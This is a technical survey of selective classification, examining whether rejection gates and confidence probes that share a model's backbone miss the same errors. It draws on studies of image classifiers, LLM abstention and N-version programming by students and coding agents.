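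*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Chow's rule to language models that reason step by step. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward, which corresponds to 1 − c. After each token, the system estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, and it stops and abstains if that probability falls below the reward for abstaining. If the probabilities are exact, the rule never does worse on average than the same model without abstention. It can do worse than a single check at a fixed point if unpromising attempts often recover before that point, because the rule will already have stopped them.

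In practice, the probability comes from a probe with roughly 10,000 parameters on the model's own hidden states. The probe was tested on olympiad mathematics problems with Phi-3, which solved 16% of them. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, against 34% for the baseline methods. Wrong answers reached the user on 3.6% of all problems, compared with 8.4% if the system had abstained at random. With the stronger model Qwen2.5, which solved 43% of the problems, 91% of the answers the system gave were correct, against 75% for the best baseline. The probe can therefore predict many of the model's errors even though it shares the model's features, but at 90% abstention it also discards more than half of Phi-3's correct answers.

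### Five reasons why a gate falls short

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real gates with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the oracle's selective accuracy is 1 when coverage Φ is at most a, and a/Φ when coverage is higher. The gap Δ(Φ) is the oracle's selective accuracy minus the real gate's. Multiplying the gap by coverage gives the joint failures above the minimum possible at that coverage, as a share of all inputs. For the hospital at 80% coverage, the gap is 5.9 percentage points, so these excess failures make up 4.7% of all scans.

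They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

Δ(Φ) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

Bayes noise, ε_Bayes, is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs. Some scans are ambiguous, and no gate that reads only the scan can remove this uncertainty, whether or not it shares weights with the policy. The approximation error, ε_approx, is how much more accurate the best possible classifier would be than the actual one on the same inputs. A network that is too small to distinguish two diseases has a high approximation error, and a gate that reads the network's features may be unable to distinguish them either.

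The ranking error, ε_rank, is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It is the difference in accuracy between the inputs the gate accepted and those it would have accepted if it had ranked them by their true probability of a correct answer. For the hospital at 80% coverage, the risks are 5.9% and 1.5%, so the ranking error is 4.4 points. This term measures the gate's quality most directly, and it is the term a separate rejector is meant to reduce.

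The statistical error, ε_stat, comes from measuring with a finite number of test inputs, n. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The last term, ε_misc, covers imperfect training and differences between the test data and the data in use. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as those differences grew.

The sum is an upper bound on the gap, and its terms overlap. In the hospital example, the chosen labels are the best ones, so the approximation error is zero. Bayes noise on the accepted scans is 5.9 points because the gate accepted so many uncertain scans. Adding the ranking error of 4.4 points gives about 10, well above the true gap of 5.9. The terms therefore identify possible causes of the gap, but not how much each contributes.

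Experiments with language models are consistent with this. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The gap, averaged over all coverage levels, was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, and disagreement may also mean that a question is hard.

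### Why rescaling confidence changes so little

Developers often try to repair a confidence score by calibrating it. A score is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Many calibration methods apply an increasing function to the score. This keeps the inputs in the same order, so at any given coverage the gate accepts exactly the same inputs. For example, no increasing function could move the hospital's unfamiliar scans, which score 0.97, below the blurred scans, which score 0.95.

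Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, where the threshold is fixed at 1 − c. If a classifier reports 0.97 whenever its true accuracy is 0.6, calibration will lower those scores and the gate will reject the inputs. But inputs with the same calibrated score can have different chances of being classified correctly. Suppose 95% of the inputs that score 0.97 have a true chance of about 0.99 and the other 5% have a chance of 0.6. The score is calibrated, since about 97% of the answers are right, but the gate still accepts every input in the 0.6 group.

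Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides the classifier's raw outputs, called logits, by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, this can't change how inputs rank by confidence. With three or more it can, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot compare two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input ranks higher. Such swaps require closely matched logits and are rare.

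Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, his doctoral thesis, reports the results of testing this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Each cell below shows the average gap, followed by the calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into bins by confidence:

| Confidence score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
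|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Self-adaptive training, which adds an "abstain" class during training, reduced the gap by 6% to 15%. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it by 16% to 24%, but this changes the answers as well as the confidence in them, so we can't credit the whole improvement to a better gate. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap by 62%, more than any change to the confidence score did. This supports building the gate on the strongest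 available backbone, even if the policy uses the same one.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether ResNet-18's features contain information about its errors that is missing from its confidence. They trained a small network on the features just before the final layer to predict whether each answer would be wrong. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, the small network added little to the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, the small network predicted errors considerably better than the confidence did.

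They prove that the ranking error is small if no such predictor can improve much on the classifier's own confidence, and conclude that the classifier is then close to the oracle. This conclusion is too strong for predictors that use a shared backbone. In the disc example, if the backbone passes on only x₂, no predictor built on it can improve on the classifier's confidence, yet a gate with access to x₁ would remove every error. The test can detect unused information about the policy's errors in the shared features, but not errors that those features don't reveal.

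### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator must also choose a threshold for the score. Lenders and colleagues describe the usual way to reach a target coverage. For example, to answer 80% of inputs, the operator sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on held-out data. This controls how often the system answers but not how often it is wrong.

To limit the selective risk, the operator needs labelled calibration data that was not used in training. Suppose that at a certain threshold the system answers 1,000 calibration inputs and gets 10 wrong. The observed risk is 1%, and the binomial distribution gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.7%. If the target is 2%, the threshold is acceptable.

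This limit is valid for a threshold chosen in advance. If the operator tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one, its result may be partly luck. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published a procedure for neural networks that accounts for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the thresholds it tries. With ten thresholds, the upper limit in the example rises to about 2.1%, so the operator would need a stricter threshold or more data.

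The method counts joint failures directly, as inputs that the system answered and got wrong, so it doesn't assume that the policy and the gate fail independently, as multiplying the policy's error rate by the gate's miss rate would. If the gate shares many of the policy's errors, coverage falls. In the disc example, every confidence threshold has a selective risk of 25%, so with enough calibration data the method would find no threshold that meets a 2% target, and the system would reject every input.

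Conformal prediction, which Rabanser also describes, provides a different guarantee. Instead of one label, the system produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − α. A simple version works as follows:

1. For each of n calibration inputs, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
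3. For a new input, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than this value.

The guarantee holds because the new input's value is equally likely to fall at any position among the n + 1 values. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but poor ones make the sets larger.

Such a set becomes a gate if the system answers only when the set contains exactly one label. A joint failure then happens only when the set misses the correct label, so the joint failure rate is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. The selective risk can be higher. With α = 5% and a coverage of 40%, it could reach 12.5% if all the misses fell among the answered inputs.

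Both guarantees apply only to inputs that resemble the calibration data, and only on average. If scans from the unfamiliar scanner make up 1% of the hospital's calibration data and the system gets 40% of them wrong, they add 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the system can still meet a 2% target. If the hospital later buys more of these scanners and the share rises to 20%, these scans alone produce wrong answers on 8% of all inputs, although neither the policy nor the gate has changed.

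## Does a trained rejection head beat the policy's own confidence?

A rejection head on a shared backbone can beat the policy's confidence if the backbone contains signs of error that the confidence doesn't reflect, as in the disc example. In image classifiers, trained heads have mostly failed to beat the classifier's confidence. In language models, whose simplest confidence scores are much worse, a trained probe sometimes does better.

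### Training the gate and the classifier together

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, train a classifier and its gate as one network with four parts:

1. A shared body, in their image experiments the standard network VGG-16, turns the image into 512 numbers.
2. A prediction head turns these numbers into class probabilities.
3. A selection head, with one hidden layer of its own, turns them into a score g between 0 and 1. The system answers if g is high enough.
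4. An auxiliary head predicts the class a second time. It matters only during training.

The training loss for a batch of images is

L = α·[Σℓᵢgᵢ / Σgᵢ + λ·max(0, c − ḡ)²] + (1 − α)·L_aux

Here ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on image i, gᵢ is the image's selection score, ḡ is the average score, c is the target coverage and L_aux is the auxiliary head's average loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32. The first term is a smooth version of selective risk, and the second penalises the network for answering too rarely.

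Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. If the head accepts all four, the expression in square brackets is 0.65. If it gives the last image a score of 0, the expression falls to 0.2. Rejecting the third image as well would lower the first term to 0.15, but coverage would drop to 50% and the penalty would add 2.

The auxiliary head has to classify every image, however low its selection score. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the training images before it had learned useful basic features, and would overfit to the wrong images. After training, the operator sets the threshold on g in the usual way, but each target coverage needs its own network.

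On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86%, against 1.05% for a standard network gated by its highest class probability. On photographs of cats and dogs, the figures were 0.35% and 0.68%. But the networks differ in both the gate and the classifier, so these results don't show which change lowered the risk.

The gate also changes the features the policy uses. When Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the last shared layer, rejected images from different classes overlapped far more in SelectiveNet than in the standard network. They suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity by not learning to tell apart images it will reject. This could make joint failures more likely, because the classifier would be worse at classifying any such image that the gate accepted by mistake.

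### Abstention outputs and separately fitted heads

Other methods add an "abstain" output to the classifier's list of classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race in which the network can bet part of its money and keep the rest. If p_y is the probability it gives to the correct class and p_abstain is the share it keeps, training maximises the average of

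log(o·p_y + p_abstain)

where o is the payoff for a winning bet. The payoff must lie between 1 and the number of classes, because otherwise the best strategy is always to abstain or never to abstain.

We can calculate that, with a payoff of 2, a perfectly trained network would assign 2(1 − p_max) to its abstention output when the most probable class has a true probability p_max above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. For example, it would assign 0.2 when p_max is 0.9. This score never rises as p_max rises, so in the ideal case the abstention output adds nothing to the class probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that the best abstention score can be calculated without training the network. They argue that the real benefit of their loss is a better hidden representation.

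Self-adaptive training, which Lang Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, also has an abstention output, but it changes the training targets too. After a period of ordinary training, each image's target moves gradually from its given label towards the network's own prediction. If the network's predictions keep differing from a label, the loss puts less weight on that label and more on abstaining. The network can then abstain on difficult or mislabelled images instead of memorising them.

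*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduces ConfidNet, a separate confidence head trained to estimate the probability that an unchanged classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose an image shows a cat, but the classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. The highest class probability is 0.6, which looks fairly confident, but the probability of the correct class is only 0.3. The correct class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet learns from labelled training images to estimate this probability using the classifier's second-to-last layer.

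In a second step, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy only to estimate confidence. After this, the gate no longer shares activations with the policy, though it started from the same weights. They report that ConfidNet predicted errors better than the highest class probability did in every setting they tested. Both methods score the same classifier's answers, so this comparison, unlike SelectiveNet's, isolates the gate's effect.

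### Discarding the trained head

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, separated the effect of the training from the effect of the gate. They trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, then tested each network twice, using first its original gate and then its highest class probability to decide when to abstain. For the two methods with an abstention output, they removed that output and recalculated the probabilities over the real classes.

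Their main experiment used ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and the network ResNet-34. Each cell below shows the selective risk in percent, first with the original gate and then with the highest class probability. The last column is a standard classifier, which has only the latter:

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
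| 100% | 13.77 / 13.77 | 13.49 / 13.49 | 13.58 / 13.58 | 14.32 |
| 90% | 9.44 / 7.89 | 8.42 / 8.11 | 8.80 / 8.04 | 8.96 |
| 80% | 6.00 / 4.47 | 5.21 / 4.52 | 5.20 / 4.46 | 4.99 |
| 70% | 3.38 / 2.21 | 3.30 / 2.58 | 2.71 / 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 50% | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.55 / 1.31 | 1.18 / 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.04 / 0.64 | 1.09 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 99.00 / 99.00 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.20 |

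Wherever the two gates differ, using the highest class probability as the gate does better. At 80% coverage, even the standard classifier beats all three specialised networks when they use their original gates. At 10% coverage, SelectiveNet's error is 99%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Changing the gate doesn't help there because the classifier itself has failed. Feng and colleagues suggest that a very low target coverage lets the network ignore almost all of its training images.

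They conclude that the earlier gains came from training a better classifier, and recommend training with one of these methods and then discarding its gate. For self-adaptive training, about half of the gain came from class probabilities that rank the errors better, and the rest came from making fewer errors. At 80% coverage, the standard classifier's conditional miss rate is 28%, while the self-adaptive network's is 31% with the abstention output and 26% with the highest class probability. If self-adaptive training had only reduced the number of errors, leaving the conditional miss rate at 28%, selective risk would have fallen from 4.99% to about 4.7%. With the highest class probability, it fell to 4.46%.

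The pattern was the same on photographs of food, where replacing the abstention output with the highest class probability cut the selective risk of self-adaptive training at 70% coverage from 4.89% to 3.52%. CIFAR-10 is a partial exception. At 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers had a selective risk of 0.30% with its abstention output and 0.43% with the highest class probability. The difference is about nine images out of 7,000, and Feng and colleagues consider such gaps too small to support a conclusion. Many of the gains originally reported for trained heads are also too small, since CIFAR-10 was a standard test for them.

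### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison, in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. On each dataset, all methods used the same type of network and the same tuning procedure. To compare results across datasets of different difficulty, they divided each method's selective risk by that of a classifier that always picks the most common class.

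An ensemble of ten networks, gated by the average of their highest class probabilities, always ranked first. On datasets with more than two classes, its relative error at 70% coverage was 0.117, against 0.127 for a single standard network gated by its own confidence. On two-class datasets, the two were about the same, at 0.363 for the single network and 0.365 for the ensemble. As in Rabanser's experiment, the ensemble's lead isn't purely due to a better gate. The ensemble also takes about ten times as much training.

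Statistical tests could not separate the ensemble from many of the other methods. The group of indistinguishable top methods had 8 to 14 members, depending on the coverage. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet each did significantly worse than the top methods at least once, while the single network using its own confidence never did. This weakens Corbière and colleagues' result, which came from a handful of image datasets. However, the benchmark used only one training-test split of each dataset, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the networks were trained again.

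Trained heads may struggle partly because a network makes few mistakes on images it has already fitted, which leaves a head trained on those images few errors to learn from. Two methods in the benchmark, REG and SELE, avoid this problem by training the classifier on half of the data and an error predictor on the other half. They were the two worst methods on datasets with more than two classes, perhaps because the classifier had lost half of its training data.

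### A worse gate may still catch different errors

These studies show that trained heads usually rank errors no better than confidence does, but not that the two miss the same errors. On 1,000 ImageNet100 images, the self-adaptive network's classifier gets about 136 wrong. At 80% coverage, the highest class probability lets 36 of those errors through, and the abstention output lets 42 through. The 42 could include all of the 36 or none of them. If they include none, a system that rejects whatever either gate rejects would catch every error, although it would classify fewer images.

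Feng and colleagues give examples in which SelectiveNet's head disagrees with the classifier's confidence, accepting images that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence and rejecting images that the classifier gets right with high confidence. They argue from these examples that a head with its own weights adds another way to fail. A useful head would instead reject images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Their selective risks combine helpful and harmful disagreements, so these results show only that the harmful ones are more common.

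There is some evidence that a trained head can catch errors the policy's own confidence misses. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot's error predictor extracted information about errors from the model's features that the confidence didn't reflect. Pugnana and colleagues also tested every method that handles more than two classes on images made of random pixels, which a good gate should always reject. On a dataset of kidney cells, most methods accepted nearly all of these images. Only REG and a version of the ensemble gated by the spread of its combined class probabilities rejected them all, even though REG was among the worst methods on ordinary errors. A gate's average ranking is therefore a poor guide to which failures it catches.

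To find out whether a head adds protection, researchers would need to combine it with the policy's confidence and compare the combination with each gate alone at the same coverage. Feng and colleagues also did not test the effect of shared weights, since every gate they compared reads from the backbone it guards.

### Repairing a poor confidence score

The highest class probability isn't always a good gate either. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) examined 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL was one of the more accurate, but its confidence scores were so poor that its selective risk never fell below 5%, however few images it answered.

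They repaired the score without retraining the network. For each image, they subtracted the average logit from all the logits, divided the results by their p-norm, which measures their overall size, and used the largest value as the confidence. The p-norm is (Σ|zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where the zᵢ are the centred logits and p is chosen using labelled images. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a selective risk of 2% while answering 55% of images.

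The repair works because it can reorder the inputs, which calibration with an increasing function can't do. Suppose two images have logits (6, 3, −9) and (2, −1, −1). Their highest class probabilities are 0.95 and 0.91, so the first ranks higher. With p = 2, their repaired scores are 0.53 and 0.82, which reverses the order. In the first image, the second-highest logit is close to the highest relative to the overall size of the logits.

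Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. For others, such as VGG16, no adjustment of the logits helped. After the repair, how well a network did at selective classification depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Choosing p took fewer than 500 labelled images, and the benefit carried over to images that Cattelan and Silva had not used for tuning. When moderate corruption reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 81% to 52%, the network could get back to 81% by answering only 41% of images with the standard score, or 48% with the repaired score.

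EfficientNet-V2-XL's gate was therefore missing errors that it could have detected from the model's own logits. Someone who saw only the original scores might have blamed the shared weights and added a separate monitor, when changing the scoring formula would have removed much of the problem. A trained head should have to beat both the original score and the repaired one.

### Language models that learn to abstain

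Developers can train a language model to say "I don't know", or they can let it answer every question and then withhold the answers with low confidence scores. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches at the same coverage. It tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

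Their analysis starts from the fact that abstention training can lower selective risk in two ways, by improving the answers or by withholding the right ones. At coverage c,

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c)·G_dis

where r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, as a share of the answers given. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

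For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and declines 30. It would have got 24 of those 30 wrong, so G_dis is 80%. Training also corrects four more answers than it spoils, so G_ans is 4/70. That leaves 40 − 4 − 24 = 12 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 17%. A gate that withheld the same questions but left the answers unchanged would have a selective risk of 23%.

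Zhang and colleagues first applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, its G_dis was 84.3%. They compared it with three confidence scores computed from the original model:

- The average log-probability of the words in the final answer had a G_dis of 59.5%.
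- Asking the model whether its answer was true had a G_dis of 74.8%.
- Semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had a G_dis of 84.6%.

So TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at deciding which questions to decline. Its advantage came from a G_ans of 5.1 percentage points. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers.

However, the simplest confidence score did far worse here than in the image experiments. The figures for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA imply that the original model got about 40% of the questions wrong. Of the answers with the lowest log-probabilities, 44% were wrong, so withholding them was barely better than withholding answers at random. The conditional miss rate was about 70%, compared with 40% for semantic entropy. This is probably because the models reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning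 reaches a name, the model is almost certain to repeat it, whether or not the name is right.

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, training for accuracy and adding a gate afterwards should work as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewarding the models only for correct answers. As gates they used semantic entropy and a linear probe on the model's last hidden state, which they fitted to answers labelled as correct or incorrect. The table shows average selective risk in percent, at the coverage of each of three methods that train models to abstain:

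| Method that sets the coverage | That method | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

The accuracy-trained model with a probe has the lowest average risk in every row, but its lead over TruthRL comes from Qwen3-8B. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, its risk was 5.1 points lower on Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points higher on average on the other two models. The absolute risks are probably somewhat too high, because the automated grader marked 25 correct answers as wrong or as abstentions in a sample of 300 outputs that people also graded.

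The probe, a trained rejection head on a shared backbone, beat scores based on the model's own outputs after accuracy training. On the original models, it did slightly worse than semantic entropy. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama, but a newly fitted probe predicted errors about as well as before. The probe also takes less compute, since semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to every question.

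Zhang and colleagues also combined two gates by fitting a probe to the questions TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B chose to answer. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model with a probe, but it did worse at higher coverage. On TriviaQA the two were about equal. So the probe could find errors among the answers the model chose to give, even though it read the same model's activations.

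## How much do the errors of related models overlap?

The gates in those experiments all use the network they guard, so we can't tell from the results how many errors the gates miss because of the sharing. To estimate that, we need to know how often two systems fail on the same inputs when they share less: the early layers, a starting checkpoint, the training data, or only the task. Even systems that share only the task fail together much more often than they would if their errors were independent.

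### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, a software technique in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

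In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if the program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

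Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

The overlap was very uneven. Of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same input. But one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323, although the Irvine program's overall failure rate was only 0.09%. As a check on the Virginia program, it would have been wrong every time the Virginia program failed. Comparing their outputs might still have revealed some of these failures, if the two programs gave different wrong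 outputs.

The students had often misunderstood the same geometry or arithmetic. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results once the computer rounds the numbers. At least two remembered only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch one-off slips but miss common misconceptions. If so, testing makes programs more reliable but their remaining failures more alike.

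Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a formula for the overlap that arises when some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

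P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step follows from the definition of variance. Suppose 90% of inputs have θ = 0.01 and 10% have θ = 0.41. The mean is 0.05, so each program fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. Even when the programs are written independently, the actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%, so when one program fails, the other also fails 34% of the time.

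The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. In an example with made-up difficulties from Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures about a hundredfold, but would cut them more than 100,000-fold if the failures were independent. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to fail on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

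The formula gives an average over possible pairs. Two particular programs may never fail together, as with 54 pairs in Knight and Leveson's data, or they may always fail together.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents in 69 configurations, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million-input trial.

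Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. A single program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected overlap, which makes the excess look milder than the students' tenfold one. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

Using a different agent reduced the overlap only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs. These figures imply that 16 of the 21 imperfect programs had identical sets of failures. The typical mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required.

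However, every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the tests had no failures. Codex would have been a perfect check on any of the others because it got this step right, while programs from most other vendors would have repeated the mistake. Ron and colleagues also found that a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from the one bad program, which the other two can outvote. A vote can't correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs make it. The study used only one specification and one program per configuration, so other tasks may produce more or less overlap.

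### Moving the branch point

Researchers can vary how much two neural networks share. An ensemble gains accuracy over a single network only if its members make different mistakes, so the gain indirectly measures how much their errors overlap.

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) tested TreeNets, ensembles whose members share their early layers and then branch. One experiment used five copies of CaffeNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by several fully connected ones. A single network classified 56.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and an ensemble of five separate networks classified 59.5% correctly. The ensemble's accuracy was 59.6% when its members shared the first convolutional layer, 59.3% when they shared the first two, 58.4% with three, 57.7% with four, and 55.3% with all five, which is worse than a single network.

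Lee and colleagues got a different result with a second architecture. Averaging four separate networks gave 64.1% accuracy, while every TreeNet reached about 65.5%, however deep the split. But the individual branches were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than separately trained networks, so averaging added only about 4 points to the branches' accuracy, compared with about 5 for separate networks. The branches' errors probably overlapped more, but sharing had improved each branch enough to compensate. Developers who build a gate on the policy's backbone face the same trade-off between individual accuracy and overlapping errors.

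*NeuroTrails* (2025) measures disagreement directly. It splits an image classifier with 12 blocks of layers into a shared backbone and three heads, each with its own starting weights and its own sparse pattern of connections. The table shows how often the heads gave conflicting answers on CIFAR-100:

| Unshared blocks per head | Images on which heads disagree | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 80.9% |
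| 4 | 11.2% | 82.9% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| 8 | 14.6% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| 12 | 16.0% | 83.6% |
| Separate ordinary networks | 15.4% | 83.6% |

In the first row, the ensemble is wrong on 19.1% of images but the heads disagree on only 2.9%, so all three heads must give the same wrong answer on at least 16.2% of images, or 85% of the ensemble's errors. A gate that withheld an answer whenever the heads disagreed would miss all of these errors.

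When each head has four blocks of its own, the heads disagree almost three quarters as much as separate networks do. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the first few unshared blocks, at least when the heads have different sparse connections. Heads with ordinary dense connections might disagree less. Accuracy peaks at eight unshared blocks per head, and *NeuroTrails* attributes the decline after that to heads contradicting each other too often.

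### Shared checkpoints and shared data

A gate can also share the policy's starting weights but not its activations, as when developers fine-tune two copies of one base model. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network with classifiers of the same design trained from random weights. The target tasks included chest X-rays, clip art and quick drawings.

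One study counted the images that one network got right and the other got wrong. It found fewer between two fine-tuned networks than between a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Unequal accuracy alone may explain part of this difference.

Fine-tuned networks also resemble each other internally more than networks trained from scratch do. On the X-ray task, Neyshabur and colleagues compared activations using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. In an early group of layers, the score was 0.82 for two fine-tuned networks and 0.01 for two networks trained from scratch. In the last group, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, so the fine-tuned networks had diverged most in their later layers. Networks with weights anywhere on the straight line between those of two fine-tuned networks also performed well. Between two networks trained from scratch, performance collapsed along the line,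 even if both had started from the same random weights. Pretraining therefore kept the networks close together in a way that a shared random start did not.

The images that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, whereas the network trained from scratch also failed on many easy images. If the network trained from scratch were used to check the fine-tuned one, it would catch some errors on ambiguous images but would also flag correct answers on easy ones.

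Two models fine-tuned from the same base model may fail on different inputs, but developers can't assume that they will. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a few separate regions of weight space. On unfamiliar data, a model tends to generalise in the same way as others in its region, but may generalise differently from models in other regions.

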